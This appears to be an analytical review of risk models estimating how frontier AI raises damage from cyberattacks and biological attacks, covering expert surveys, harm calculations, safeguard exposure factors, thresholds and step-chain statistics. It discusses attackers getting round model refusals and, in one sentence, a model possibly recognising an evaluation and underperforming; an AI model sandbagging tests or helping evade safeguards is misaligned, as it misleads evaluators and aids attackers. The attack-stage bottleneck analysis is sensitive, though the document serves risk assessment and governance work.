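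Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), call code of this kind an "elite exploit". It requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs remotely with at least an administrator's privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. They consider it much harder to produce than the rest of a worm, so they asked how much the damage would increase if AI removed this obstacle.

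The Elite Exploit Uplift scenario is precise enough to test. In it, a study at the end of 2025 finds that, with access to the best AI, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The scenario assumes by default that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first survey in July and August 2025, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. They read a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' estimates, and they could not discuss their answers. A second survey that winter again included 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

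| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

(The 12% and 5% are worked back from the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times.)

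The experts' totals are harder to believe than the increases. Halstead and Righetti put average damage from 2009 to 2025 at around $1 billion a year, and they call the experts' baseline totals implausible. The experts' other answers also imply much less damage. From their estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm, Halstead and Righetti calculate expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the first such attack, compared with the $15 billion the experts gave for all attacks.

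Very unlikely disasters may explain much of this gap. Respondents produced the totals by dividing their probability among ranges of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, so it could account for most of the superforecasters' $10 billion baseline. An answer of 0.01% would have added a tenth as much, and there are no data to determine which is right. If respondents exaggerate such disasters equally in both scenarios, dividing one total by the other largely cancels the error. This may be why the increases are similar, at roughly three to five times, across both questions and both groups.

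Halstead and Righetti also built a small risk model. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, they multiply the probability that the class could launch such a worm by the probability that at least one of its members would want to. They combine the five results as in an OR gate to get the probability that at least one class attacks, then multiply that by the damage from an attack, which they put at between $1 billion and $150 billion. In this model, Elite Exploit Uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage, counting only the first major attack.

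The model also shows a disagreement that can't be seen in the direct estimates. Experts, superforecasters and the authors gave totals of the same order of magnitude but attributed the danger to different attackers. They disagreed most about whether states would be willing to release a worm and how capable mid-level groups are. A developer would need to answer both questions to decide whom to keep from using its AI model.

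AI progress quickly overtook the survey's forecasts of when the capability would arrive. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates for each group). In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced working exploits for Firefox flaws 181 times, compared with only two for Claude Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. None of the exploits Anthropic described met all four criteria for an elite exploit, but Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a downloadable model this capable, without safeguards, would satisfy their scenario. The damage estimates were conditional on the capability arriving, so the error in the dates doesn't refute them.

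### From $500 billion of cybercrime to added harm

Anterola and colleagues start from total worldwide losses of $500 billion a year, a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates and relied mainly on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Their figure includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, and starting from that number would divide every result below by about 30.

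Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each one they calculate

added harm = baseline attempts × percentage increase in attempts × success rate of the added attempts × harm per success

For phishing that steals passwords, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The table groups the ten kinds of attack by the skill of the attacker. Its figures are for a scenario in which a model as capable as Mythos Preview is available to the public through an API, which lets customers use the model without having a copy of it.

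| Attacks, from least to most skilled | Baseline harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Password phishing, simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks using unknown flaws or software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
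| Disruption of infrastructure, national-scale intrusions | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| **Total** | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

Only two inputs, the $500 billion and the 60% success rate for added attacks on large companies, come directly from outside sources. The 60% comes from an AISI test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten tries. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the rest themselves, including how the baseline divides among the ten kinds of attack and how many attempts AI adds.

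The test result has little effect on the total. If the model had never completed the simulated attack, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because the test doesn't affect the estimates for phishing, fraud and simple malware. The total therefore depends mostly on the assumed growth in those common crimes.

The estimate of AI's added harm depends on how the baseline is divided between the number of attempts and their success rate. For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success, which gives a baseline of $100 billion. Elsewhere in the paper, they multiply step probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware model and get a success rate of 8.4% for this kind of intrusion. At that rate, about 300,000 attempts would produce the same baseline. If AI added 10% more attempts and 60% of the added attempts succeeded,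 the added harm would be $12 billion with the first division and $71 billion with the second. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between 8.4% and 60% but do not resolve it.

The calculation also counts only the harm from added attempts. If existing attackers used the same AI and their success rates rose to match, phishing would cost a further $16 billion (80 million × 0.02 × $10,000). Across the first three rows of the table, the further harm would be $96.5 billion, more than the published total. However, the authors assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI-assisted defence cancelled all the added harm in the first two rows, about $18 billion would remain.

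Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even if baseline losses are only $100 billion. But $1 billion is 0.2% of their central baseline. If every assumed increase in attempts were 68 times smaller, with phishing attempts rising by 0.3% instead of 20%, the added harm would still reach $1 billion. Almost any AI that is useful to criminals would add that much harm, so the $1 billion threshold can't help a regulator decide which models need stronger safeguards.

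### What safeguards are worth

To compare ways of releasing a model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for unrestricted public access through an API. They build the factor from the share of attackers who can get access, how much of the model's capability they keep, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection. They then add an allowance for leaks.

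| Release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | near 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

To bring the harm down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The assumed factors for vetted customers reduce it to about 0.5%, so if the true figure is just over three times that, this kind of release also fails. The authors assumed every factor in the table and want auditors to replace these assumptions with measurements, such as how often a false identity gets past a company's checks and how often users get round a model's refusals.

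The GovAI survey is a reason to doubt at least one set of factors. Halstead and Righetti asked how the risk would change if developers released the model only through an API and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Respondents generally thought this would hinder low-skilled attackers most, because skilled groups could evade the restrictions or steal the model. Anterola and colleagues assume the reverse for safety filters. In their table, filters remove 40% of the added harm from the least skilled attackers and 55% from the most skilled.

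A fixed factor also can't show how risk changes over time. One policy in the survey gives selected defenders four months with an unrestricted model before anyone can download it. The median respondent in each group expected both this policy and the restricted API to reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, but individual answers varied widely. Some respondents doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to be greatest in the first weeks or months after a release, while users are still installing patches, and consider the longer-term effect unclear.

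The cost method values a safeguard by how much it forces the attacker to spend. If AI saves an attacker $18,000 on weaponization but bypassing the model's refusals costs $10,000, the attacker gains only $8,000. The safeguard loses most of its value if one attacker finds a bypass and shares it, because the $10,000 is then spread over many attacks. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) similarly proposes judging decoy computer systems by the costs they impose on intruders as well as by how many intruders they detect.

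### Choosing a threshold

The cost method can help a developer decide what to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, similarly advises developers to identify the steps that hold attackers back most and focus on keeping their models from helping with those. But a list of bottlenecks doesn't show how large a saving for attackers society should tolerate. The worm survey links an amount of damage to a capability that researchers could measure. However, it covers only the case where a model enables 25% of hackers, so a developer whose model enabled 10% would have to guess the damage.

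Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on how often a model completes the simulated network attack, rather than on dollars. They would require stronger safeguards once that rate is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of tries fixed in advance. They calculate a confidence interval for the true completion rate and require its lower end to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough to cross the threshold.

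Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero doesn't guard against luck, because the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, the type used here, is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One completion in ten tries gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which is enough to pass. Requiring a lower end above 5% would guard against luck. Mythos Preview would pass that test, with six completions in ten and a lower end of about 26%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would not, with two in ten and a lower end of about 3%.

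## Models of AI-assisted biological attacks

Researchers can let an AI model attack a simulated company network and count how often it completes the attack. But nobody can safely rehearse a whole biological attack, and large real ones have almost never happened. Models of biological attacks therefore depend even more than cyber models on how analysts divide an attack into stages and on expert judgment about each stage.

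### The published step chains

Most versions of the attack chain contain some form of five stages: intention, ideation (planning the attack), acquisition, production and release. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain like this to compare a few powerful potential attackers, such as governments, with many more weak ones, such as amateurs. In their model, power raises the chance of success at every step. If the chain is long, a successful attack most likely comes from a powerful attacker. As the chain gets shorter, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source.

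Suppose, for illustration, that 10 strong attackers succeed at any given step 90% of the time, 10,000 weak attackers succeed 30% of the time, and everyone tries once. If an attack requires seven steps, the strong attackers achieve 4.8 successes on average and the weak ones 2.2. If it requires five, the averages are 5.9 and 24. Removing two steps therefore gives the strong attackers about 23% more successes and the weak ones about eleven times as many. This example assumes that all steps are equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest ones limit attackers most, so removing two easy steps would matter much less.

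In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied the chain to ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. Their version has seven steps, and they judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, build, learn and weaponisation. To avoid making uncertain judgements look objective, they use a verbal scale from British intelligence analysis, with terms such as "realistic possibility", instead of giving probabilities. They argue that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain, which would favour weaker attackers. But the number of steps affected doesn't show how much shorter the chain becomes, because a step counts as easier whether its chance of success rises from 90% to 95% or from 1% to 50%.

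*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts with the AI model instead of the attacker. The model's capability is the hazard, the release of a biological agent is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. Between the hazard and the consequence, an attacker uses an AI design tool to design, produce and release the agent. Chin assigns no probabilities and uses the pathway to show where safeguards could be added before or after developers release the tool. Because every attack on this pathway uses AI, an analyst would need a second pathway without AI to estimate a baseline.

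Anterola and colleagues present the model closest to a calculation in a July 2026 paper on thresholds, which covers biology as well as cyberattacks. They use six stages and identify the main barrier at each. Some of these barriers are the need for tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice rather than reading.

| Stage | Main barrier | Tests of how much AI could help |
|---|---|---|
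| Ideation | Information | AI models have reached the top of the main test |
| Acquisition | Physical, plus screening | One, with an unpublished method |
| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | Several, some with room for improvement |
| Formulation | Tacit knowledge | One, which a single company uses |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | None specific to this stage |
| Evasion | Institutional | None listed |

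Not every attack requires all six stages. An attacker who uses a known agent, as in the paper's scenario for novices, can skip enhancement. Evasion includes avoiding identification afterwards, but an attack can kill many people even if the police later catch the attacker. Evasion also includes getting past screening, which is already a barrier to acquisition. An analyst who multiplied all six probabilities could therefore count screening twice and include obstacles the attacker doesn't have to overcome. Both mistakes would make the result too low.

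### How a fourfold uplift can add almost nothing

Language models mostly supply information, so they help most with ideation. Whether that matters depends on which change in risk one measures, proportional or absolute. The probabilities in the following chain are invented, and each is conditional on success at the earlier stages. The chain leaves out intention, which determines how many people try.

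| Stage | Baseline | AI helps with ideation | AI helps with production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Acquisition | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Production | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Release | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Whole attack** | **4 in 100,000** | **16 in 100,000** | **16 in 100,000** |

When AI raises the probability of ideation from 0.2 to 0.8, the whole attack becomes four times as likely, however improbable the physical stages are. The probabilities of the other three stages multiply to 0.0002 in both cases, so they cancel out when one total is divided by the other.

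The absolute increase in probability is 0.6 × 0.0002, or 12 in 100,000. If ten groups tried each year, one would succeed every 625 years on average instead of every 2,500. Even if ideation were certain to succeed, the physical bottleneck would limit the probability of the whole attack to 0.0002, or 20 in 100,000.

A fourfold improvement in production has the same effect, as the last column shows. Production is the bottleneck, and it matters because its probability could rise a hundredfold, while that of ideation can rise at most fivefold, from 0.2 to 1. If production were certain to succeed and nothing else changed, the attack would succeed 400 times in 100,000.

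A small absolute change can still matter if success would be catastrophic. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, the extra 12 in 100,000 chance of success adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. An analyst therefore needs to know the number of attempts and the harm per success before calling the change negligible.

Anterola and colleagues mix the two ways of measuring change. They argue that gains at ideation and enhancement may not meaningfully affect risk while acquisition, formulation and delivery remain difficult. That can be true in absolute terms. But they also say that such gains leave the probability of success unchanged, which contradicts their own multiplication formula unless those stages are already close to certain. They describe both stages as saturated at this point, although elsewhere they report that the best models score about 52% on the main test of enhancement.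 (Human experts score about 22%.)

They also qualify the reassurance by recommending OR gates for acquisition and delivery, because each stage offers alternative routes. The OR gates raise the estimate only if the original number describes a single route. An expert who estimates the chance of getting through the stage by any means has already included the alternatives.

The barriers may also weaken over time. Anterola and colleagues cite AI systems that plan experiments, and others that use smart glasses and robots to guide laboratory workers. Such tools could turn some physical and practical problems into information problems. The cited work doesn't demonstrate a complete attack, but it is a reason to re-estimate the difficulty of the later stages regularly.

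### Why the July 2026 paper set no biological threshold

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could propose a threshold based on how often a model completes a simulated attack. For biology, they describe what a threshold would look like but conclude that the evidence is too thin to put one into use. They identify these gaps:

- No test is at once unsaturated, accepted beyond a single company and relevant to the whole chain.
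- No published study gives expert estimates of AI uplift for every stage, measured against an explicit baseline and validated across companies.
- Estimates are missing above all for acquisition, formulation and delivery, the stages that limit attackers most.
- Nobody has a test specifically for delivery.
- The number of attacks, their success rate and the harm they cause are all unobserved for sophisticated modern attacks.

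Several studies come close to filling the second gap. A RAND study compared attack plans that people made with and without AI, but it scored each plan as a whole rather than stage by stage. Anthropic's trials cover most of the chain, but only in the laboratory, and outsiders can't repeat them. SaferAI's elicitation goes step by step but concerns cyberattacks. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on a biological version, and SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling.

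Analysts can compare a ransomware model with crime statistics and correct it, but for a biological model they have to estimate how likely a hypothetical person would be to succeed at a stage that hardly anyone has attempted. Anterola and colleagues conclude that expert elicitation can refine such estimates but can't validate them against attacks that never happened. They don't suggest any values for the number of attacks or the harm per successful attack.

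The proposed threshold would be crossed if, in simulations, AI multiplied the probability of success by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile. Most of the increase would have to come from acquisition, formulation and delivery. Without that condition, more than doubling the chance of success at ideation alone would be enough, because the overall probability would rise by the same factor.

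Read literally, the 90th-percentile rule is met if just one simulated case in ten exceeds a doubling. Very uncertain experts could therefore trigger the threshold even if their best guess was that AI made no difference. That may be sensible caution, but it makes the width of the experts' ranges as important as their central estimates.

The figure of two comes from Anthropic's trials, which scored participants' written laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the twofold increase Anthropic had preset as a signal. Judges found the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that these differences may be noise, or that the newer model may have recognised the test and underperformed. A more basic problem is that doubling a plan's score doesn't necessarily double its chance of success, because the better plan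 may contain the same fatal mistake as the weaker one.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview found "no single plan" that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. An uplift ratio alone doesn't measure the likelihood of success, because a plan can improve a great deal and still have almost no chance of working.

### From a laboratory result to a yearly probability

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes a different approach and puts a number on every factor. Righetti, who also co-wrote the study of computer worms, considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a virus. The model starts from the size of the population and narrows it down:

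1. Count the people with enough education and money, in three groups.
2. Estimate what share of each group could complete the laboratory work.
3. Estimate what share of those could also overcome the practical and security obstacles outside the laboratory.
4. Estimate what share of the people who remain would try in a given year.
5. Multiply by the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, which Righetti puts at 20%.
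6. Multiply by the number of deaths in such an epidemic, with a central value of 2.5 million.

The AI scenario assumes two hypothetical study results. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises from 1% to 11% the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a specified laboratory task within three months. In the second, AI also helps such people write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The table shows how Righetti changes the factors in response, before any safeguards. The last row is the product of the central values above it.

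| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

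(The published tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as a success rate.)

Adding the groups and multiplying by 20% gives a yearly probability of an epidemic of about 0.16% at baseline and 1.14% with AI. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives 0.15% and 1.05%. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to about 13% with AI.

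Less than half of this increase follows directly from the hypothetical trial. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate changes, the probability rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. It reaches 0.69% if the other two groups also improve as Righetti assumes, and 1.14% only if people without PhDs also become twice as willing to attack. A laboratory trial can't test this last assumption, but Righetti reasons, plausibly, that more people might try if they knew that AI had made success much more likely.

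The second study's result doesn't change any number by itself. Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out, so the success rate at the next stage stays at 26%. AI would help people overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, but the extra people who got through the laboratory stage because of AI would on average be less able than those who could have done so without it.

How long attackers would persist also affects how to interpret a trial's results. Righetti estimates that, of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. An AI that helped only people willing to work for a year would therefore not help most potential attackers. A three-month trial is closer to the effort that attackers would make, although its participants may have very different motives for continuing.

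Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6%, a similar multiple to Righetti's. They had read a draft containing his numbers, which weakens this support for his estimate. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. In several cases, one reviewer's range for a factor did not overlap with another's.

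Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures are medians of the simulation, and a few very large epidemics would make the averages higher. In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because each epidemic would be worse. A step chain that ended at release would leave out most of that increase.

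### The near-zero baseline

The historical record provides little evidence about whether any of these probabilities is right. Righetti cites a review that counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. Murray and colleagues point out that a lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. If the yearly probability of an epidemic attack had been above about 6%, the chance of fifty years without one would have been less than one in 20. But the record is compatible with both of Righetti's estimates, since fifty years would pass without such an attack about 93% of the time at a yearly probability of 0.15%, and about 59% of the time at 1.05%.

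Starting from known plots gives a very different baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used one in 23 of them, or 26%. An AI-assisted plan passes the framework's reliability threshold if the likelihood of use is at least 26% and the likelihood of mass casualties is at least 4%.

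These percentages are compatible with a near-zero rate of epidemics because they apply only to recorded plots and include much simpler attacks. They are also a poor measure of uplift, since a plan no more likely to succeed than past plots would already reach the threshold. The database excludes undiscovered plots, so the true share that led to an attack could be higher or lower than 26%.

The number of people who would attempt an attack is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti estimates from past cases that there are about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. A comparison with other rare kinds of violence gives about 0.1, and some answers in a survey of experts and forecasters were as high as 100. Official records may also miss many cases. For one toxin, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of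 people with such intentions was above ten.

If willingness were a tenth of Righetti's estimate in every group, both with and without AI, the baseline would fall to about 0.015% and the AI scenario to about 0.105%. AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but it would add only 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.9. The ratio is easier to estimate than the added risk because unknown factors that are the same with and without AI cancel out. But a government can't calculate expected deaths from the ratio alone, because that calculation depends on those factors. The ratio is also undefined when the baseline is zero, so if nobody succeeds without AI and two people in 50 succeed with it, the useful figure is the 4% success rate with AI.

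A ratio from a trial also applies only to the kind of person who took part. In Righetti's model, science graduates account for about 19% of the baseline risk. When their success rate rises elevenfold and nothing else changes, total risk rises by a factor of

0.19 × 11 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.9

The uplift passes through in full for the graduates, but the other 81% of the risk stays the same.

Forecasters seem to have allowed for something similar. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about a laboratory trial with novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked respondents to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given this fivefold uplift, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 slightly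 more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The formula above gives the same increase if novices account for a third of the risk. However, the forecasts also covered accidental releases, which would not be affected by AI assistance to novice attackers, and some respondents may have doubted that success in a trial would carry over to a real attack.

The number of people who become capable can matter more than how much any one of them improves. In Righetti's simulation, AI raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000. Multiplying the simulation's central values shows that biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of expected attacks at baseline but only a fifth with AI, even though AI doubles their success rate in the laboratory. Science graduates account for 60% of expected attacks with AI. Each graduate is still far less likely than a PhD biologist to succeed or to try,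 but there are more than a hundred times as many graduates.

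## Dependence between steps

When attackers differ in ability, most of those who complete the early steps of an attack are the more able ones, who are also more likely to complete the later steps. An analyst who ignores this can underestimate the chance of a successful attack by a factor of nearly ten, as a small example shows.

### Five steps and two kinds of attacker

Suppose an attack has five steps and 100,000 people attempt it. Half are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9, and the other half are unskilled and pass each step with probability 0.1. For any one person, passing a step does not change the chance of passing the next.

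Half the attackers in the example are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half are unskilled and succeed with probability 0.1. A skilled attacker completes all five steps with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and an unskilled one with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, so the overall probability is the average of the two, 29.5%. Multiplying the average success probabilities of the five steps would wrongly give 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

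The chain rule gives the same answer if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps:

| Step | Skilled people who pass | Unskilled people who pass | Total | Share of those who passed all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 40,500 | 500 | 41,000 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 36,450 | 50 | 36,500 | 0.890 |
| 4 | 32,805 | 5 | 32,810 | 0.899 |
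| 5 | about 29,525 | fewer than 1 | 29,525 | 0.900 |

The product of the last column is 0.500 × 0.820 × 0.890 × 0.899 × 0.900 = 0.295. The analyst doesn't need to know which attackers are skilled, because each step filters out unskilled ones and so raises the conditional probability of success at the next step.

Skill is a common cause here, meaning that it moves the probabilities of several steps together. The example is extreme, because real attackers of one type rarely differ this much. If the two groups passed each step with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the true probability of passing every step would be 8.5%, and with 0.6 and 0.4 it would be 4.4%. Multiplying the average probabilities would still give 3.1% in both cases.

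Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. They explain that the assumption is common because the number of pairwise correlations to estimate grows much faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters have 10 correlations, and ten have 45.

### Conditioning only on the previous step

SaferAI's experts condition each step only on the one just before it. Murray and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that every tactic in their models is necessary.

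The five-step example is a counterexample if the steps are separate tasks that everyone attempts, such as writing malware and finding a way into a network. All five are necessary. Of the 100,000 people, 50,000 pass the second task, and 45,000 of these are skilled. Their average chance of passing the third is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same holds for every later pair of tasks, so the shortcut gives

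0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.226

or 22.6% instead of 29.5%. The difference comes from 9,000 people who passed the second task but had failed the first. Their attacks have already failed, yet the shortcut counts them when it estimates the third task. Only half of them are skilled, so they pull the estimate down from 0.89 to 0.82.

Now suppose the steps are locked doors in a corridor, and nobody can try the second door without getting through the first. Everyone who has passed the second door has then passed both, so conditioning on the second also conditions on the first, and the shortcut gives the correct 29.5%. The shortcut is also correct if earlier steps add no information about the next step once the result of the previous one is known. Knowing only that every step is necessary for the attack does not establish either condition.

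Only some steps in the ransomware chain require the steps before them. A gang can't run code on a company's machines before getting into them. But it can collect files from the first machine it enters without spreading to others, and it can keep in contact with its malware without having collected anything. Murray and colleagues add that the order in which they multiply the tactics' probabilities need not match the order of the attack. This makes it harder to assume that success at one tactic implies success at all those listed before it.

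The SaferAI team used more information than its argument requires. It justified the 90% for collecting data partly by assuming that the gang already had administrator control, which is gained three steps earlier in the chain. It made the same assumption for lateral movement, which comes two steps after the gang gains that control. If the experts who estimated AI uplift also assumed the gang had completed every earlier step, their estimates fit the full chain rule, and the calculation is sounder than the team's argument for it suggests.

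### Common causes in the ransomware model

The team repeatedly cites the same defences to justify its baseline values. Detection software and the staff who respond to its alerts affect execution, privilege escalation, discovery and lateral movement. A network in which every machine can reach every other makes the last three easier. A company weak in one of these respects is therefore weak at several steps.

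For execution, discovery and lateral movement, the team cites estimates that about half of companies have XDR, a type of detection system. But companies where the gang has already run its code are less likely to have XDR. Suppose execution succeeds at 20% of companies with XDR and 80% of those without, which gives the model's average of 50%. Then only a fifth of the companies where it succeeds have XDR. Suppose also that lateral movement succeeds at 50% of companies with XDR and 80% of those without. The average over all companies is the model's 65%, but the average over companies where the gang has run its code is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 74%. The team chose 65% by judgement, not by a calculation like this, so nobody can tell how much of the correction it already includes.

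SaferAI tries to limit such problems when choosing steps. Murray and colleagues avoid steps that would send the attack down different paths, and steps whose failures would repeat those of earlier ones. The ransomware model therefore has no separate step for hiding from defenders. The gang's skill at hiding still affects several other steps, so it is a common cause. The quality of the gang's preparation is another, because well-made malware is more likely to get past antivirus software and to stay hidden afterwards.

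The same difficulty arises within a single step. A gang may have to move between machines many times, and the experts give one probability for all of the moves. If the gang needs ten moves and each works 90% of the time, the chance that all ten work is 35% if they are independent, but close to 90% if they all depend on the same stolen password. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a method which has worked once may work again, and that experts have to allow for this mentally.

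### Two partial remedies in the SaferAI models

In SaferAI's Bayesian networks, arrows run from the AI's benchmark scores to the steps they inform. Murray and colleagues argue that these shared parents help capture correlations between steps. The shared parents would solve the five-step problem if AI were the reason attackers differed. If the skilled half were the people with access to a strong AI system, the analyst could calculate the chance of success with the AI (59%) and without it (0.001%), then average the two.

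Both of SaferAI's published AI cases fix the benchmark scores at one level for every attacker, so the scores can't explain why some attackers succeed at step after step while others fail. AI is also a weak common cause in the ransomware model. If half of the gangs had the AI of late 2025 and the rest had none, averaging the steps before multiplying would lower the result by only about 0.2 percentage points, because this AI changes each step only slightly. Differences in attackers' skill and victims' defences could easily matter more.

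The other remedy is to take all the values in a simulated draw from the same expert, which preserves disagreement between experts but has no effect when they agree. For example, if every expert knows that half of the attackers are skilled, they all answer 0.5 when asked about each step separately, and every draw gives 3.1%.

Sampling one expert at a time also leaves out links between that expert's own uncertainties, because the simulation draws a value for each step separately from the expert's ranges. The chance that initial access, execution and privilege escalation all land above their 95th percentiles in one draw is therefore 1 in 8,000. If the expert's uncertainty about all three came from a single unknown, such as how closely small companies monitor their networks, the chance would be 1 in 20. Drawing the steps separately makes extreme results look too rare at both ends of the range.

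The number of attackers may also depend on their chance of success. Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt attacks that are more likely to work, but they don't model this connection. Suppose there are equal chances of 10 gangs that succeed 5% of the time and 30 gangs that succeed 15% of the time. If each gang makes 200 attempts, the two cases produce 100 and 900 successful attacks, an average of 500. Multiplying the average number of gangs (20) by 200 attempts and the average success rate (10%) gives only 400.

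### AI can change who reaches the next step

Dependence also complicates estimates of uplift. Suppose AI raises unskilled attackers' chance of completing the first of the five steps from 0.1 to 0.9 and helps with nothing else. The average for that step rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An analyst who updated this average but kept the other four conditional probabilities would conclude that the chance of a successful attack had risen from 29.5% to 53%.

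In fact it would barely change, because the unskilled attackers who now pass the first step still have only a 0.1 chance at each remaining step, and almost all of them fail later. The first step no longer filters them out, so the conditional probability of passing the second falls from 0.82 to 0.5. Righetti's bioterrorism model allows for the same effect among people who complete the laboratory work only because of AI.

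An expert who re-estimates every step for a world with AI can account for the change, but in the ransomware model the experts did not re-estimate the four steps with the highest baselines. If AI helps weaker gangs reach those steps, the old values may be too high. They could also be too low, since AI might help strong gangs most, or help weak gangs with the later steps as well.

### A product that is exact and still neglects correlation

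Anterola and colleagues define each probability in their cyber model as conditional on all prior phases, so they are right that the model doesn't need to assume each phase depends only on the one before. A few lines later, they say that "cross-stage correlation is neglected", but in the section on biology they call the same kind of product of probabilities exact.

These statements are compatible because one is about the formula and the other is about the numbers put into it. In the five-step example, the formula is exact with the values 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.899 and 0.9. If an analyst enters 0.5 five times and labels every entry "conditional on all earlier steps", the formula is still correct, but the numbers are mislabeled. Conditional probabilities can leave out correlation between steps only if the steps are independent.

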